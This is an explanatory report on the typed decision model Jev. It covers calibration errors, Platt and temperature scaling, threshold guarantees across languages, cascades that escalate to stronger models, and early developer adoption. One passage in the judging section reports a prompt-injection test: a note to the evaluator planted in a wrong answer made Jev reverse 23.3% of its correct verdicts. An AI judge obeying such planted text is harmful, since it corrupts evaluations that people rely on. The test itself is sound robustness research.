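At the second company only a tenth of the mail is spam, so 2,000 messages include 200 that are spam and 1,800 that are legitimate. If spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before, Jev gives 0.70 to 14 of the spam messages and 54 of the legitimate ones. Of these 68 messages, 14 are spam, so the right probability is about 0.21.

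A developer who knows how common each answer is in both places can correct for the difference. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the rule: multiply each option's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They describe a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. If Jev's probabilities were right before the outage, a message it rated 0.60 likely to be a complaint should now get:

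(0.60 × 0.4/0.1) ÷ (0.60 × 0.4/0.1 + 0.40 × 0.6/0.9) = 2.40 ÷ 2.67 = 0.90

A program with a threshold of 0.90 would keep sending such messages to a person, even though it could now handle them itself.

Jev does not reliably use the odds it is given. Molas cites posts in which Jev put the probability of heads at 0.92 for a fair coin. Islam describes a similar test with a fair die, in which Jev chose face 1 in all 400 trials with an average probability of 82.9% and was right 19.0% of the time. These results suggest that putting a base rate in the prompt, such as the share of complaints, is no substitute for correcting the output.

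Iqbal and colleagues also measured how much a changed mix of labels matters in practice. They resampled five public datasets to change how common each label was, then compared Jev with a smaller model trained on each dataset. Across 50 altered mixes, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the trained model's on only one dataset, a set of financial texts, where it grew by 1.7 percentage points more. The error Jev already had was a bigger problem. On a set of hateful and offensive posts, Jev gave 45.5% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. Molas is correct about the principle, but on this evidence a developer's first concern is whether Jev can judge the task at all.

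### Repairing probabilities that rank cases well

Molas's own remedy is to treat Jev's outputs as scores, because they rank examples well, and to convert them into probabilities with a few hundred labelled examples. He suggests Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of each probability p, or ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), with two fitted numbers:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

In the spam example, b is 1 and a is ln(1/9), or about −2.20, so a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.21. The developer does not need to know the spam rates, because fitting the curve to labelled messages gives approximately these values.

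As long as b is positive, the correction never changes the order of the cases, so it doesn't change the AUC, the measure of ranking that the scam-call study reported as AUROC. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested this on search results, where a model judges whether a passage is relevant to a query. After Platt scaling, all but one of the models had similar calibration errors, between 0.094 and 0.124. Their AUCs still differed, at 0.861 for Jev, 0.878 for an open decision model and 0.766 for a small conventional ranker.

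Recalibration cannot add information that is missing from the scores. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of predicting which scientific papers a conference will accept, used Platt scaling to reduce Jev's calibration error to about 0.02. But the corrected probabilities never exceeded about 60%, so they could not be used to identify any paper that was very likely to be accepted.

### The Verne test: 1,232 messages to a bank

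Islam, a data engineer at Verne, wanted to know whether Jev's probabilities were good enough for routing customer messages. On September 30 she ran version 1.13 on 1,232 messages from the public Banking77 dataset, asking it to choose the customer's reason for writing each message from 77 options.

Jev was right 79.5% of the time, but the average probability it gave its answers was 88.1%. It gave 41% of its answers a probability of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right.

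The expected calibration error was 0.086, equal to the gap between Jev's average confidence (88.1%) and its accuracy (79.5%). The two figures match only if Jev was overconfident in practically every group of answers, since underconfidence in some groups would have partly cancelled the overconfidence in the averages. Some of the apparent errors may be due to the dataset, because Yang and colleagues found disputed labels among bank messages of this kind.

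An error that runs in one direction is a good candidate for temperature scaling, the one-number adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used on a chat model. A developer who has only the final probabilities can apply it by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling:

corrected probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The developer fits T on labelled examples, picking the value that makes the correct labels most probable overall.

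Islam repeated the fit on 50 random splits of the data and measured the error on messages left out of the fit. With 50 labelled messages, the median error fell by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400, it fell only to 0.058. The fit estimates only one number, so 50 labels are enough to do it fairly well, and more labels don't help with errors that this number cannot correct.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the messages the program will receive. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) cites a study of a Turkish decision model in which temperature scaling lowered the error on the development data but raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 on new support questions.

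Temperature scaling can't make Jev more accurate, because the most probable option stays the most probable. It also can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1.00. In 6.2% of the bank messages, Jev gave the correct reason a probability of 0, so using its second choice would not have recovered those cases either. In the tests of *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, about three quarters of Jev's answers were at 1.00, so the audit did not apply temperature scaling to Jev.

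For routing, Islam recommends setting the threshold from the accuracy measured on one's own labelled messages, not from the stated probabilities. With a target of 95% accuracy, about 58 to 60% of the bank messages could be routed without human review. The overconfidence does little harm here because this method uses the probabilities only to rank the answers.

### Police crash reports

Some uses depend on the probabilities themselves. A road-safety office can estimate how many crashes involved a tired driver by adding up the probabilities over all its reports, but the total will be right only if the probabilities are calibrated. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested Jev on the written accounts that Texas police officers attach to crash records. They asked 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, including whether the text mentioned alcohol, fatigue, phone use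 or a vehicle defect. The run cost $30.22.

To check Jev's answers, three trained coders read 400 of the accounts without seeing its output. They recorded what the officer had written rather than what had probably happened, and made 2,416 usable yes-or-no judgments on 16 questions. The sample contained extra cases where Jev was unsure, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all the accounts.

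Jev's average probability of yes was 4.8%, while the weighted share of yes answers among the human judgments was 2.7%. An office that added up Jev's probabilities to count the yes answers would have overcounted by almost 80%. The calibration error of 0.0231, or 2.31 percentage points, is nearly as large as the 2.7% share the office would be trying to measure.

But the probabilities were also not extreme enough, unlike those for the bank messages. Rafe and Das fitted the Platt formula and found a = −0.82 and b = 1.63, which changes a stated 0.90 to 0.94, 0.50 to 0.31 and 0.05 to 0.004. Most of the overcount came from the huge number of accounts that mentioned nothing of the kind, because Jev gave them probabilities that were small but still too high.

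The researchers then repeatedly fitted the correction on half of the accounts and tested it on the other half. The error fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, by a factor of 3.3. They estimate that the labelling took about 3.4 hours per coder, which is little time for correcting a collection that could run to five million accounts. They also fitted a separate correction for each of the 11 questions that had enough positive examples, and this helped on 10 of them.

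Part of the excess at the low end comes from rounding. Jev returned these probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million yes-or-no answers, so the lowest probability it gave was 0.01. The official crash records list phone use in 0.43% of cases. If that were the true rate, 100,000 accounts would include 430 with phone use, but Jev's probabilities would add up to at least 1,000, even if every one were 0.01. For mentions of pregnancy, 80% of Jev's estimated total came from accounts to which it gave a probability of 0.01.

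Recalibration can lower those values, because the corrected numbers don't have to be multiples of 0.01, but it cannot distinguish one account at 0.01 from another. The limit also seems to depend on the question type, since Jev did return zeros for the bank messages, where it had to choose from a list.

### Accuracy and calibration against two language models

Rafe and Das gave the same accounts and instructions to two frontier language models and asked them to write down a probability for each answer.

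| Model | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 |

Claude was clearly more accurate than Jev, while the difference between Jev and GPT-5.6 Sol was within the margin of error. Sol's probabilities were much better calibrated than Jev's, and Claude's were slightly worse. Sol's result is awkward for TypeSafe because Almeida argues for Jev partly on the grounds that language models write unreliable probabilities. Both language models could reason before answering, and Rafe and Das estimate that even a mid-priced language model would cost about 52 times as much as Jev for this job. Still, a model evidently doesn't need Jev's kind of interface to give good probabilities, and the interface doesn't guarantee them.

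Jev also did poorly on four questions, which the overall F1 does not show. It scored 0.69 on vehicle defects, 0.52 on driving the wrong way, 0.49 on intentional acts and 0.45 on unbelted occupants. Changing the threshold did not reliably improve these scores. On three of the four questions, at least one of the language models scored 0.88 or more with the same instructions, so the information was in the text and Jev missed or misread it. Wrong-way driving was hard for all three models.

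The probabilities are therefore more useful for some questions than for others. After recalibration, Rafe and Das estimated that the accounts would add 1,334 injury or fatal crashes a year involving phone use to the 732 in the official fields. The coders had confirmed 90% of the phone-use cases that Jev found and the official record lacked. They confirmed only 15% of such cases for unbelted occupants, so the 1,049 crashes that the method adds for unbelted occupants are mostly Jev's mistakes.

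Jev was overconfident about bank messages and too cautious about crash reports, and how well its probabilities match outcomes can differ even within one specialty. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), its probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on exam questions. With a threshold of 0.90, Jev would have left about a quarter of the questions to a doctor and got 1.5% of the rest wrong. But it was overconfident when diagnosing patients from 52 descriptions. Fifty-two cases allow only a rough estimate, but a hospital that had validated Jev on exam questions would have had the wrong correction for its patients.

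### Whether the probabilities are consistent with one another

A model can be well calibrated and still give inconsistent answers to related questions. For example, it might give 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, although probability theory requires the two numbers to add up to 1. Someone who accepted these as fair prices for $1 bets would pay $1.30 for both bets and get back exactly $1.

*Beyond Calibration* tested 480 pairs of statements and their negations, whose probabilities should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read its token probabilities and by 0.122 when it wrote the probabilities out. Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Jev was more consistent than Qwen under either method, but its errors were still about five times what random variation between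 calls would produce.

Jev's errors lean towards yes, which is why its separate probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to more than 1. A developer can reduce this bias by also asking the negated question, then averaging the original answer with 1 minus the second answer. In the betting example, that gives (0.7 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.55. If Jev overstates both answers by the same amount, the errors cancel. The extra question costs little and helps most near the middle of the scale, where most of Jev's inconsistencies occur.

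### Rewording a rule

The way developers phrase their instructions can also affect Jev's accuracy a great deal. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with machine-generated cases whose correct answers follow from explicit rules. One task was to set a support ticket's priority using a rule that combined the customer's urgency, anger and service tier. Jev applied the rule better than the open decision models did, but its accuracy ranged over 24 percentage points depending on how the researchers worded the rule, compared with 12 to 18 points for one family of open models. The researchers wrote those wordings in good faith, and deliberately misleading ones lowered Jev's accuracy further.

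On the main calibration questions in TypedBench, Jev was always underconfident. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as any other model's, so it remained useful for deciding which cases to check. However, Jev was overconfident when the researchers removed the customer's tier from the ticket. Two priority levels then fitted equally well, but Jev gave one of them an average probability of 0.89.

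An underconfident model can lead a program that weighs costs to choose the more expensive option. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of being high priority, ranking a high-priority ticket too low costs $2, and ranking a low-priority one too high costs $1. The program should choose "low", at an expected cost of 0.10 × $2 = $0.20. If the model puts the chance of high priority at 40%, the program calculates $0.80 for "low" and $0.60 for "high" and chooses "high", which really costs 0.90 × $1 = $0.90 on average. Taking the model's top answer, "low", would have been cheaper. Sharma and colleagues found that the same thing can happen with Jev when the two kinds of mistake have different costs.

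### When an option's name contradicts its description

A developer would expect an option's description, not its name, to decide what the option means. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* with 1,200 questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the work of AI agents. In one question, "yes" originally meant a human should inspect the agent's work and "no" meant no one needed to. The researchers then swapped the two names, so that "no" meant a human should inspect the work, and changed nothing else.

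After the swap, a model that followed the descriptions would have picked the same meaning under its new name, but Jev switched to the other meaning in 32.5% of cases. Its AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is chance, and changing the threshold cannot improve the ranking. The open model Laya did worse, with an AUC of 0.232 after the swap, which means it mostly ranked the cases backwards.

The names caused the problem. When they were "0" and "1" or "A" and "B", the same swap changed only about 2% of Jev's decisions, not much more than the 1.3% that changed when the researchers repeated the request. Neutral names also did not make Jev less accurate on the original questions, so Sun and colleagues recommend using them and putting the meaning in the descriptions.

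Few developers would deliberately define "no" as yes, but it is easy to create a less obvious mismatch, such as naming an option "accepted" when its description says that the system has accepted an alert as a genuine threat. The descriptions should also be equally detailed. The first version of the tests in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* gave one option a vague catch-all description, and the open models favoured whichever option had the more specific one. Several studies reviewed in *Typed Decision Models* found that misleading text added to the state can also change a model's answers.

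### A 95% guarantee in other languages

A company may want to promise that at least 95% of the decisions it automates will be right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the October audit, tested whether such a promise holds when the language changes. It gave Jev short voice-assistant requests, translated into 52 locales (languages or regional varieties), and asked it to choose the user's intention from five options. The audit set the threshold for automating a decision using 1,000 English requests. It then repeated the procedure on 2,000 resampled sets of those requests and counted the promise as kept in a locale if it failed in no more than 5% of the repetitions.

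With the English threshold, the promise held in only 8 of the other 51 locales. In the remaining 43, it failed in 31% to 100% of the repetitions. Jev's calibration error was still low in every locale, between 0.009 and 0.030.

These results are compatible because Jev was about 96% accurate in English, so a threshold that accepted more than 99% of requests still met the 95% target. In the other locales Jev's accuracy was 0.3 to 9.4 points lower, and a drop of about one point was enough to miss the target. Jev's stated probabilities must have fallen roughly in step with its accuracy, or the calibration error would have grown, but the threshold was too low to filter out enough of the less certain answers. The natural remedy would be to choose a new threshold from labelled examples in each language. This worked for Laya in most locales, although Laya then automated fewer decisions.

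Typing errors and related noise caused the same problem on a smaller scale. They lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but the 95% guarantee still failed in 9 of 12 conditions.

Even with the right kind of data, the usual way of choosing a threshold is unsafe. A developer might take the lowest threshold at which 99% of the accepted answers in a labelled sample are correct. Because the sample only just meets the target at that threshold, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 99% as above it. When the audit tested Jev on Portuguese requests, thresholds chosen this way missed the target in 39% of samples. A stricter method called Learn then Test accepts a threshold only if such a good sample result would be unlikely with a true accuracy below the target. It missed the target in 1.4% of samples, but the share of requests handled automatically fell from 85% to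 34%.

Jev's rounding makes that loss worse. In the Portuguese test, 728 of 1,000 answers had a probability of exactly 1.00, and 724 of those (99.45%) were right, barely above the target. No higher threshold could separate the safest of these answers from the rest. In many samples the strict method therefore approved no threshold, and every request went to a person.

The strict method also sets a minimum number of labels. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the chance that n answers in a row are all correct is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A developer therefore needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors before promising 95%, and 299 before promising 99%.

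## Jev as a first filter: product matching, judging and text labelling

A threshold determines which of Jev's answers a program accepts, but the rejected cases still need an answer. The usual solution is escalation, which *Typed Decision Models* found in studies of judging, text labelling, agent control and data coding. It has four steps:

1. Jev answers every case.
2. The program accepts each answer whose confidence reaches the threshold.
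3. It escalates the remaining cases to a fallback, which can be a stronger model or a person, as with doubtful crash records.
4. The fallback's answer replaces Jev's.

Researchers call the whole arrangement a cascade. Its average cost per case is:

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

Here c₁ is Jev's cost per case, c₂ is the fallback's, and r is the share of cases that the program escalates. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured fees of $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for Jev and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. If the program escalates 30% of cases, 1,000 judgments cost $0.044 + 0.30 × $12.18 = $3.70, or about 30% of GPT-6 Astra's fee for judging them all. Jev's fee is so small that the saving depends almost entirely on how many of its answers the program can accept.

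A cascade saves less when the fallback model is also cheap. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured a cost of $0.027 per 1,000 items for Jev and $0.055 for Gemma 4 31B, an open language model. Every item incurs Jev's fee, which is 49% of Gemma's, so a cascade that escalated more than about 51% of items to Gemma would cost more than using Gemma for everything.

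The value of c₂ should also be the average for the escalated cases, which tend to cost more. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the program escalated 31.5% of cases, but the cascade cost 41.4% of GPT-6's full fee.

### 9,081 uncertain product matches

Pricogni, a product by the developer paddo, pairs a retailer's products with competitors' listings to compare prices. When the brands match but the product names are only weakly similar, the software marks the pair as uncertain and leaves it for a person to review. There were 9,081 such pairs, and nobody had time to work through them.

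In one evening, paddo wrote about 150 lines of code that sent each pair to Jev with two questions. One, a Noul, was whether both listings were for the same product, in the same variant and pack size. The other, a Choice, was what the main difference was, with options such as pack size, shade and "flanker", meaning a different product from the same brand's range. The code treated a probability of 0.8 or more as a match and 0.2 or less as a mismatch. The run took 13 minutes and 22 seconds and cost $0.32.

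| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 4,443 | 49% |
| Match | 1,952 | 21% |
| Left for a person | 2,686 | 30% |

The Choice also helped explain why there were so many uncertain pairs. Jev labelled 4,216 of them as flankers, such as a shampoo and conditioner from the same range in matching bottles. paddo had assumed that pairs with the same brand and size but different names were probably shade variants.

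paddo then read 50 of the verdicts, about half a percent of the total. All 20 mismatches in the sample were right. Two of the 20 matches were arguable, because the competitor's listing left out part of the variant name. Of the ten pairs left for a person, eight deserved a human check and two should have been mismatches. paddo counts 48 of the 50 as correct, which includes the two arguable matches.

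The result is promising, but the sample is too small to rule out many errors. Even with a perfect score on 20 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%, or some 600 pairs wrongly marked as mismatches in the whole queue. Wrong matches would do more harm, because Pricogni would compare the prices of different products. If both arguable matches were wrong and the sample were typical, there would be about 195 wrong matches.

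paddo was the only reader and acknowledges that 50 verdicts cannot test calibration. No other model judged the same pairs, so a cheap language model might have done as well. For now, the software stores Jev's verdicts but does not act on them. The remaining 2,686 pairs still need a person, and nobody was clearing the original queue.

### Judging AI answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others, for example by asking which of two answers is better. Li and colleagues compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on two sets of such pairs. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, both scored 92.5%, although in an earlier version of the paper Jev was 1.3 points behind. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct answer to difficult questions, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%.

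The tie on RewardBench may overstate Jev's accuracy. A member of the team reviewed the disputed items in a sample of 400 pairs without seeing the official labels or the judges' verdicts. With the corrections from that review, GPT-6 was 3.0 points ahead. In general, Jev kept up when the judge could see the answer in the text and fell behind when it had to work something out. On logic puzzles, Jev scored 68.4% and GPT-6 95.9%.

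Most of Jev's errors on these pairs had low confidence, so a cascade could catch them. Li and colleagues showed Jev each pair twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results:

probability that A is better = (probability with A first + probability with B first) ÷ 2

If Jev gives A a probability of 0.97 in one order and 0.81 in the other, the average is 0.89. This is below the study's main threshold of 0.9, so the pair goes to GPT-6. The researchers chose this threshold using 96 pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others. They also ran the cascade live on 510 of those pairs, and later tested 570 new pairs from two sets where they expected Jev to be weak.

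| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Live run, 510 pairs | – | 92.5% | 93.1% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| New sets, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

In the live run, the fairest test of speed, the median time fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. The slowest cases got only slightly faster, because an escalated pair has to wait for both models. The 0.6-point difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

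The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two models made different mistakes. Of the study's 1,500 RewardBench pairs, Jev was right on 60 that GPT-6 got wrong, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that Jev got wrong. Jev's confidence was also useful for choosing which cases to escalate. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and a test of factual accuracy, the cascade scored 90.2%, while escalating cases at random for the same money would have scored 89.0%.

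The cascade saves less on tasks where Jev is weaker. On the new sets, where Jev trailed by 14 points, the cascade had to escalate three quarters of the pairs to match GPT-6 exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the extreme case, where a decision model performs almost at chance and escalates 90 to 100% of its cases. The cascade then saves almost nothing, even if the model is well calibrated.

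Those 570 pairs were also a test of how to choose a threshold. For each set, Li and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs and allowed the cascade to be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6. The obvious rule is to take the cheapest threshold that meets this limit on the labelled pairs. In simulations, thresholds chosen this way broke the limit on other pairs about 45% of the time. A stricter rule reduced that to about 5% by also subtracting a margin for chance:

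average difference − 1.645 × s ÷ √n ≥ −0.02

Here n is the number of labelled pairs. The difference for each pair is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right and 0 otherwise, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Suppose that in 100 pairs there are two where only GPT-6 is right and none where only the cascade is right. The average difference is −0.02, which satisfies the obvious rule. Subtracting the margin of about 0.023 gives −0.043, so this threshold fails the stricter rule.

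The fee percentages make Jev look better than a comparison with a cheaper judge would. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-6 and was 1.1 points more accurate across the same three benchmarks, which makes it a better baseline for a cascade. Jev also made more high-confidence errors when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. In those cases, a cascade with a 0.9 threshold would have scored 89.1%, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6.

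In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. The cascades started with either Jev 1.14 or a decision model from Perplexity and escalated some pairs to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions, the cascades scored 90.7% when they escalated 10% of pairs and 91.7%, the same as Opus alone, when they escalated 17%. On JudgeBench, they scored only 92.3% even when they escalated 60% of pairs, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

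When a program has many answers to the same question, it can call the stronger model first instead. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question, and Jev then checked 16 candidate answers against it. Jev's top-ranked candidate was correct 90.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% when GPT-5.6 judged the candidates with reasoning. The cost per question fell from $0.0827 to $0.0051 because GPT-5.6 ran once instead of 16 times.

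Both arrangements need further testing before they are used on hostile text. When Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of a pair, Jev reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and Opus reversed 0.4%.

### Labelling text for social science

Social scientists often need to label thousands of posts or conversations, for example by the writer's stance or the emotion expressed. Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with 19 language models on 18 such tasks. They used three tasks for a pilot and based the main results on the other 15.

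The researchers used macro-F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, with a median gap of 11.6 points. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers chose the best model separately for each task, using the same results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score of any single model, at 66.9 compared with Jev's 58.1.

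Jev labelled all 7,977 items for $0.21. The language models cost between $0.34 and $62.99, which leaves plenty of room for savings with the expensive ones. The cascade results are median accuracies over the 15 tasks:

| Fallback | Fallback alone | Cascade | Share of fallback's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.8% | 67.4% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.2% | 63.9% | 27% |

Jev can therefore be a useful first stage even when it is too inaccurate to use alone. But the result on any one task may be far from the median over all 15. Ibrahim and Zaki also tried six thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, so a researcher who had to choose a threshold in advance might do slightly worse.

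Despite the good median, Jev was overconfident on the empathy task, in which models judged how much empathy a reply in a peer-support conversation expressed. It gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those were right, barely above the 37.1% base rate. A cascade with that threshold would have accepted all of those answers, though most were wrong.

Escalating more of them would not have helped much, because the best language model had a macro-F1 of 31.4 on this task, compared with Jev's 26.9. A small model that earlier researchers had trained on labelled examples scored 71.6. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence on a small labelled set for each new concept before using it to accept answers. Here, the check would also have shown that a language model was the wrong fallback.

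### A cheaper cascade without Jev

Most of these savings are relative to using an expensive model alone. A developer could instead start with a cheap language model that calls a stronger one when needed. *Typed Decision Models* found five studies in which a program escalated Jev's uncertain answers to another model, but only one of them compared Jev with a cheap language model as the first step.

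*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) describes an agent that used Jev to choose its next action and called Qwen3.8-Max, a strong language model, when Jev's confidence was low or the task required writing. On Wu and Lim's own benchmark of 100 tasks, this agent succeeded 95% of the time and made 72.7% fewer calls to Max than an agent that used Max for every step. A cascade from the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash to Max succeeded 87% of the time and avoided only about half of the calls to Max.

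The advantage disappeared on τ²-bench, an outside test in which agents help simulated users while following a set of rules. Wu and Lim ran each setup on the same 60 tasks:

| Setup | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max alone | 90.0% | $0.211 |
| Flash alone | 76.7% | $0.019 |
| Flash, calling Max when needed | 91.7% | $0.041 |
| Jev cascade, threshold 0.5 | 85.0% | $0.057 |
| Jev cascade, threshold 0.8 | 81.7% | $0.127 |

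The better Jev cascade cost 39% more than the cascade without Jev and completed four fewer tasks. The difference in tasks completed is not statistically significant with only 60 tasks, but there is no sign that Jev justified the extra cost.

Part of the problem is that an agent also has to write messages. Wu and Lim placed Flash between Jev and Max to write these, so Jev was an extra stage and could not replace the cheap language model. The researchers also found no failures caused by an agent picking the wrong tool in any of the 300 runs, so Jev had none to prevent.

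Another of their tests suggests that Jev is better at choosing an action than at deciding whether to act. It picked the right software function 98.4% of the time, but was only 52.0% accurate at judging whether any function was appropriate. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.7 would have let many of them through.

### Judges that repeat Jev's mistakes

Cascades have a different weakness in detailed grading. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave Jev and three low-priced language models 5,003 judgments to make on writing that human raters had already judged. Each judgment was about whether, or how well, a piece of writing met one criterion, such as the grammar of a student's essay.

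The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded criteria, 84 in all, and looked up what the three language models had answered. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that 50.3% would do so by chance, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct grade.

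Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors, so escalating these cases to them would have cost money and corrected very few.

Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about the correct grade. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. On most of the graded sets, Jev and the language models were also stricter than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, clearer criteria would help more than a stronger judge, but they did not test this.

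A cascade still matched the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of the study's nine sets. But with thresholds chosen on separate data, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and the cascades trailed it on six of the nine.

### Why the two stages must make different mistakes

A cascade and its fallback give the same answer to every escalated case. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the cases that Jev keeps:

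cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = (kept cases only Jev gets right − kept cases only the fallback gets right) ÷ all cases

Suppose Jev keeps 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. If the fallback would make the same 20 mistakes, the cascade is as accurate as the fallback alone and saves almost 70% of its cost. If the fallback would get those 20 right but miss 30 others that Jev gets right, the cascade is one point more accurate. If the fallback would get all 700 right, the cascade is two points less accurate.

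A cascade can therefore still save money when Jev and the fallback make the same mistakes, but its accuracy is limited because raising the threshold cannot correct an error that the fallback repeats. To be more accurate than either model alone, a cascade needs a fallback that makes different mistakes, and Jev must have low confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

A fallback model can help even if it is only slightly more accurate than Jev. In *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), a study of Indonesian regional languages, Jev scored a macro-F1 of 62.9 on emotion labels, and IndoBERT, a small model trained for the task, scored 64.7. Sending the 30% of cases where Jev was least confident to IndoBERT raised the score to 67.6, because the two models failed on different items. This added about six milliseconds on a laptop for each case sent to IndoBERT. A team with enough labelled data may therefore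 do better with a small task-specific model as the fallback than with another general-purpose model.

Two models can score equally well without complementing each other. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested a cascade that passed 22% of cases from Jev to a Qwen model on one dataset. Jev alone scored 73.2%, the Qwen model alone scored 73.3%, and the cascade scored 73.3%. Most of the study's cascades to Qwen models produced no clear gain over the better model alone.

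*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev with a frontier language model at checking whether source documents supported a set of claims. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, although the language model cost 187 times as much. Jev was right on 41 claims that the language model got wrong, and the language model was right on 34 that Jev got wrong. A cascade that escalated some claims from Jev to the language model could therefore improve on both, if Jev's confidence showed which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong. But Jev's probabilities were better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones than at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and the study could not show that escalating by confidence worked better than escalating at random.

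## Developers' use in the first weeks: Vercel and GitHub

Developers started using Jev before any of the academic studies appeared. On September 18, 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, reported how many of its customers had tried Jev in the model's first 24 hours on Vercel's AI Gateway.

### Nearly 13% of paid teams in a day

Vercel's AI Gateway gives developers access to many providers' models through one access key and one web address, according to TanStack's *Vercel AI Gateway*, a guide to a software package that connects to the service. Without it, a developer who uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needs an account and a key for each company. The developer still chooses the provider for each request. Because all requests go through Vercel, the company can compare how quickly its customers adopt competing models. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens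 a month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

Vercel added Jev on September 16, the day after the launch, and its competitor Netlify followed on September 17, according to Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026). Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that Jev reached 10% of paid teams within 18 hours and nearly 13% within 24. No other recent launch reached 7% in its first 24 hours. Vercel puts Jev's share at twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and more than six times that of Claude Fable 5.1, which implies shares of about 6.5% and 2%.

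These figures are shares of teams, which makes launches easier to compare because the gateway is growing fast. In July, its customers' spending rose by 37% while the average price per token fell by 13.6%, so the number of tokens must have grown by about 59% (1.37 ÷ 0.864 = 1.59) in one month. If the number of teams is growing too, a September launch will reach more of them than an equally popular launch in the spring, but comparing shares corrects for that. The claim about "gateway history" has less support, since the published chart covers only recent launches.

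Vercel does not define a paid team or set a minimum amount of use. A single request is presumably enough, so a developer who used Jev only once, on a support ticket, counts as much as a company that automates a million decisions. The 13% therefore measures reach and could be high even if few teams kept using Jev.

Developers also had good reasons to try Jev once. At its list price, a thousand 1,000-token test requests cost about four cents in total. TypeSafe had a waitlist for its own service until September 20, so some developers may have used Vercel simply because they could get Jev there immediately.

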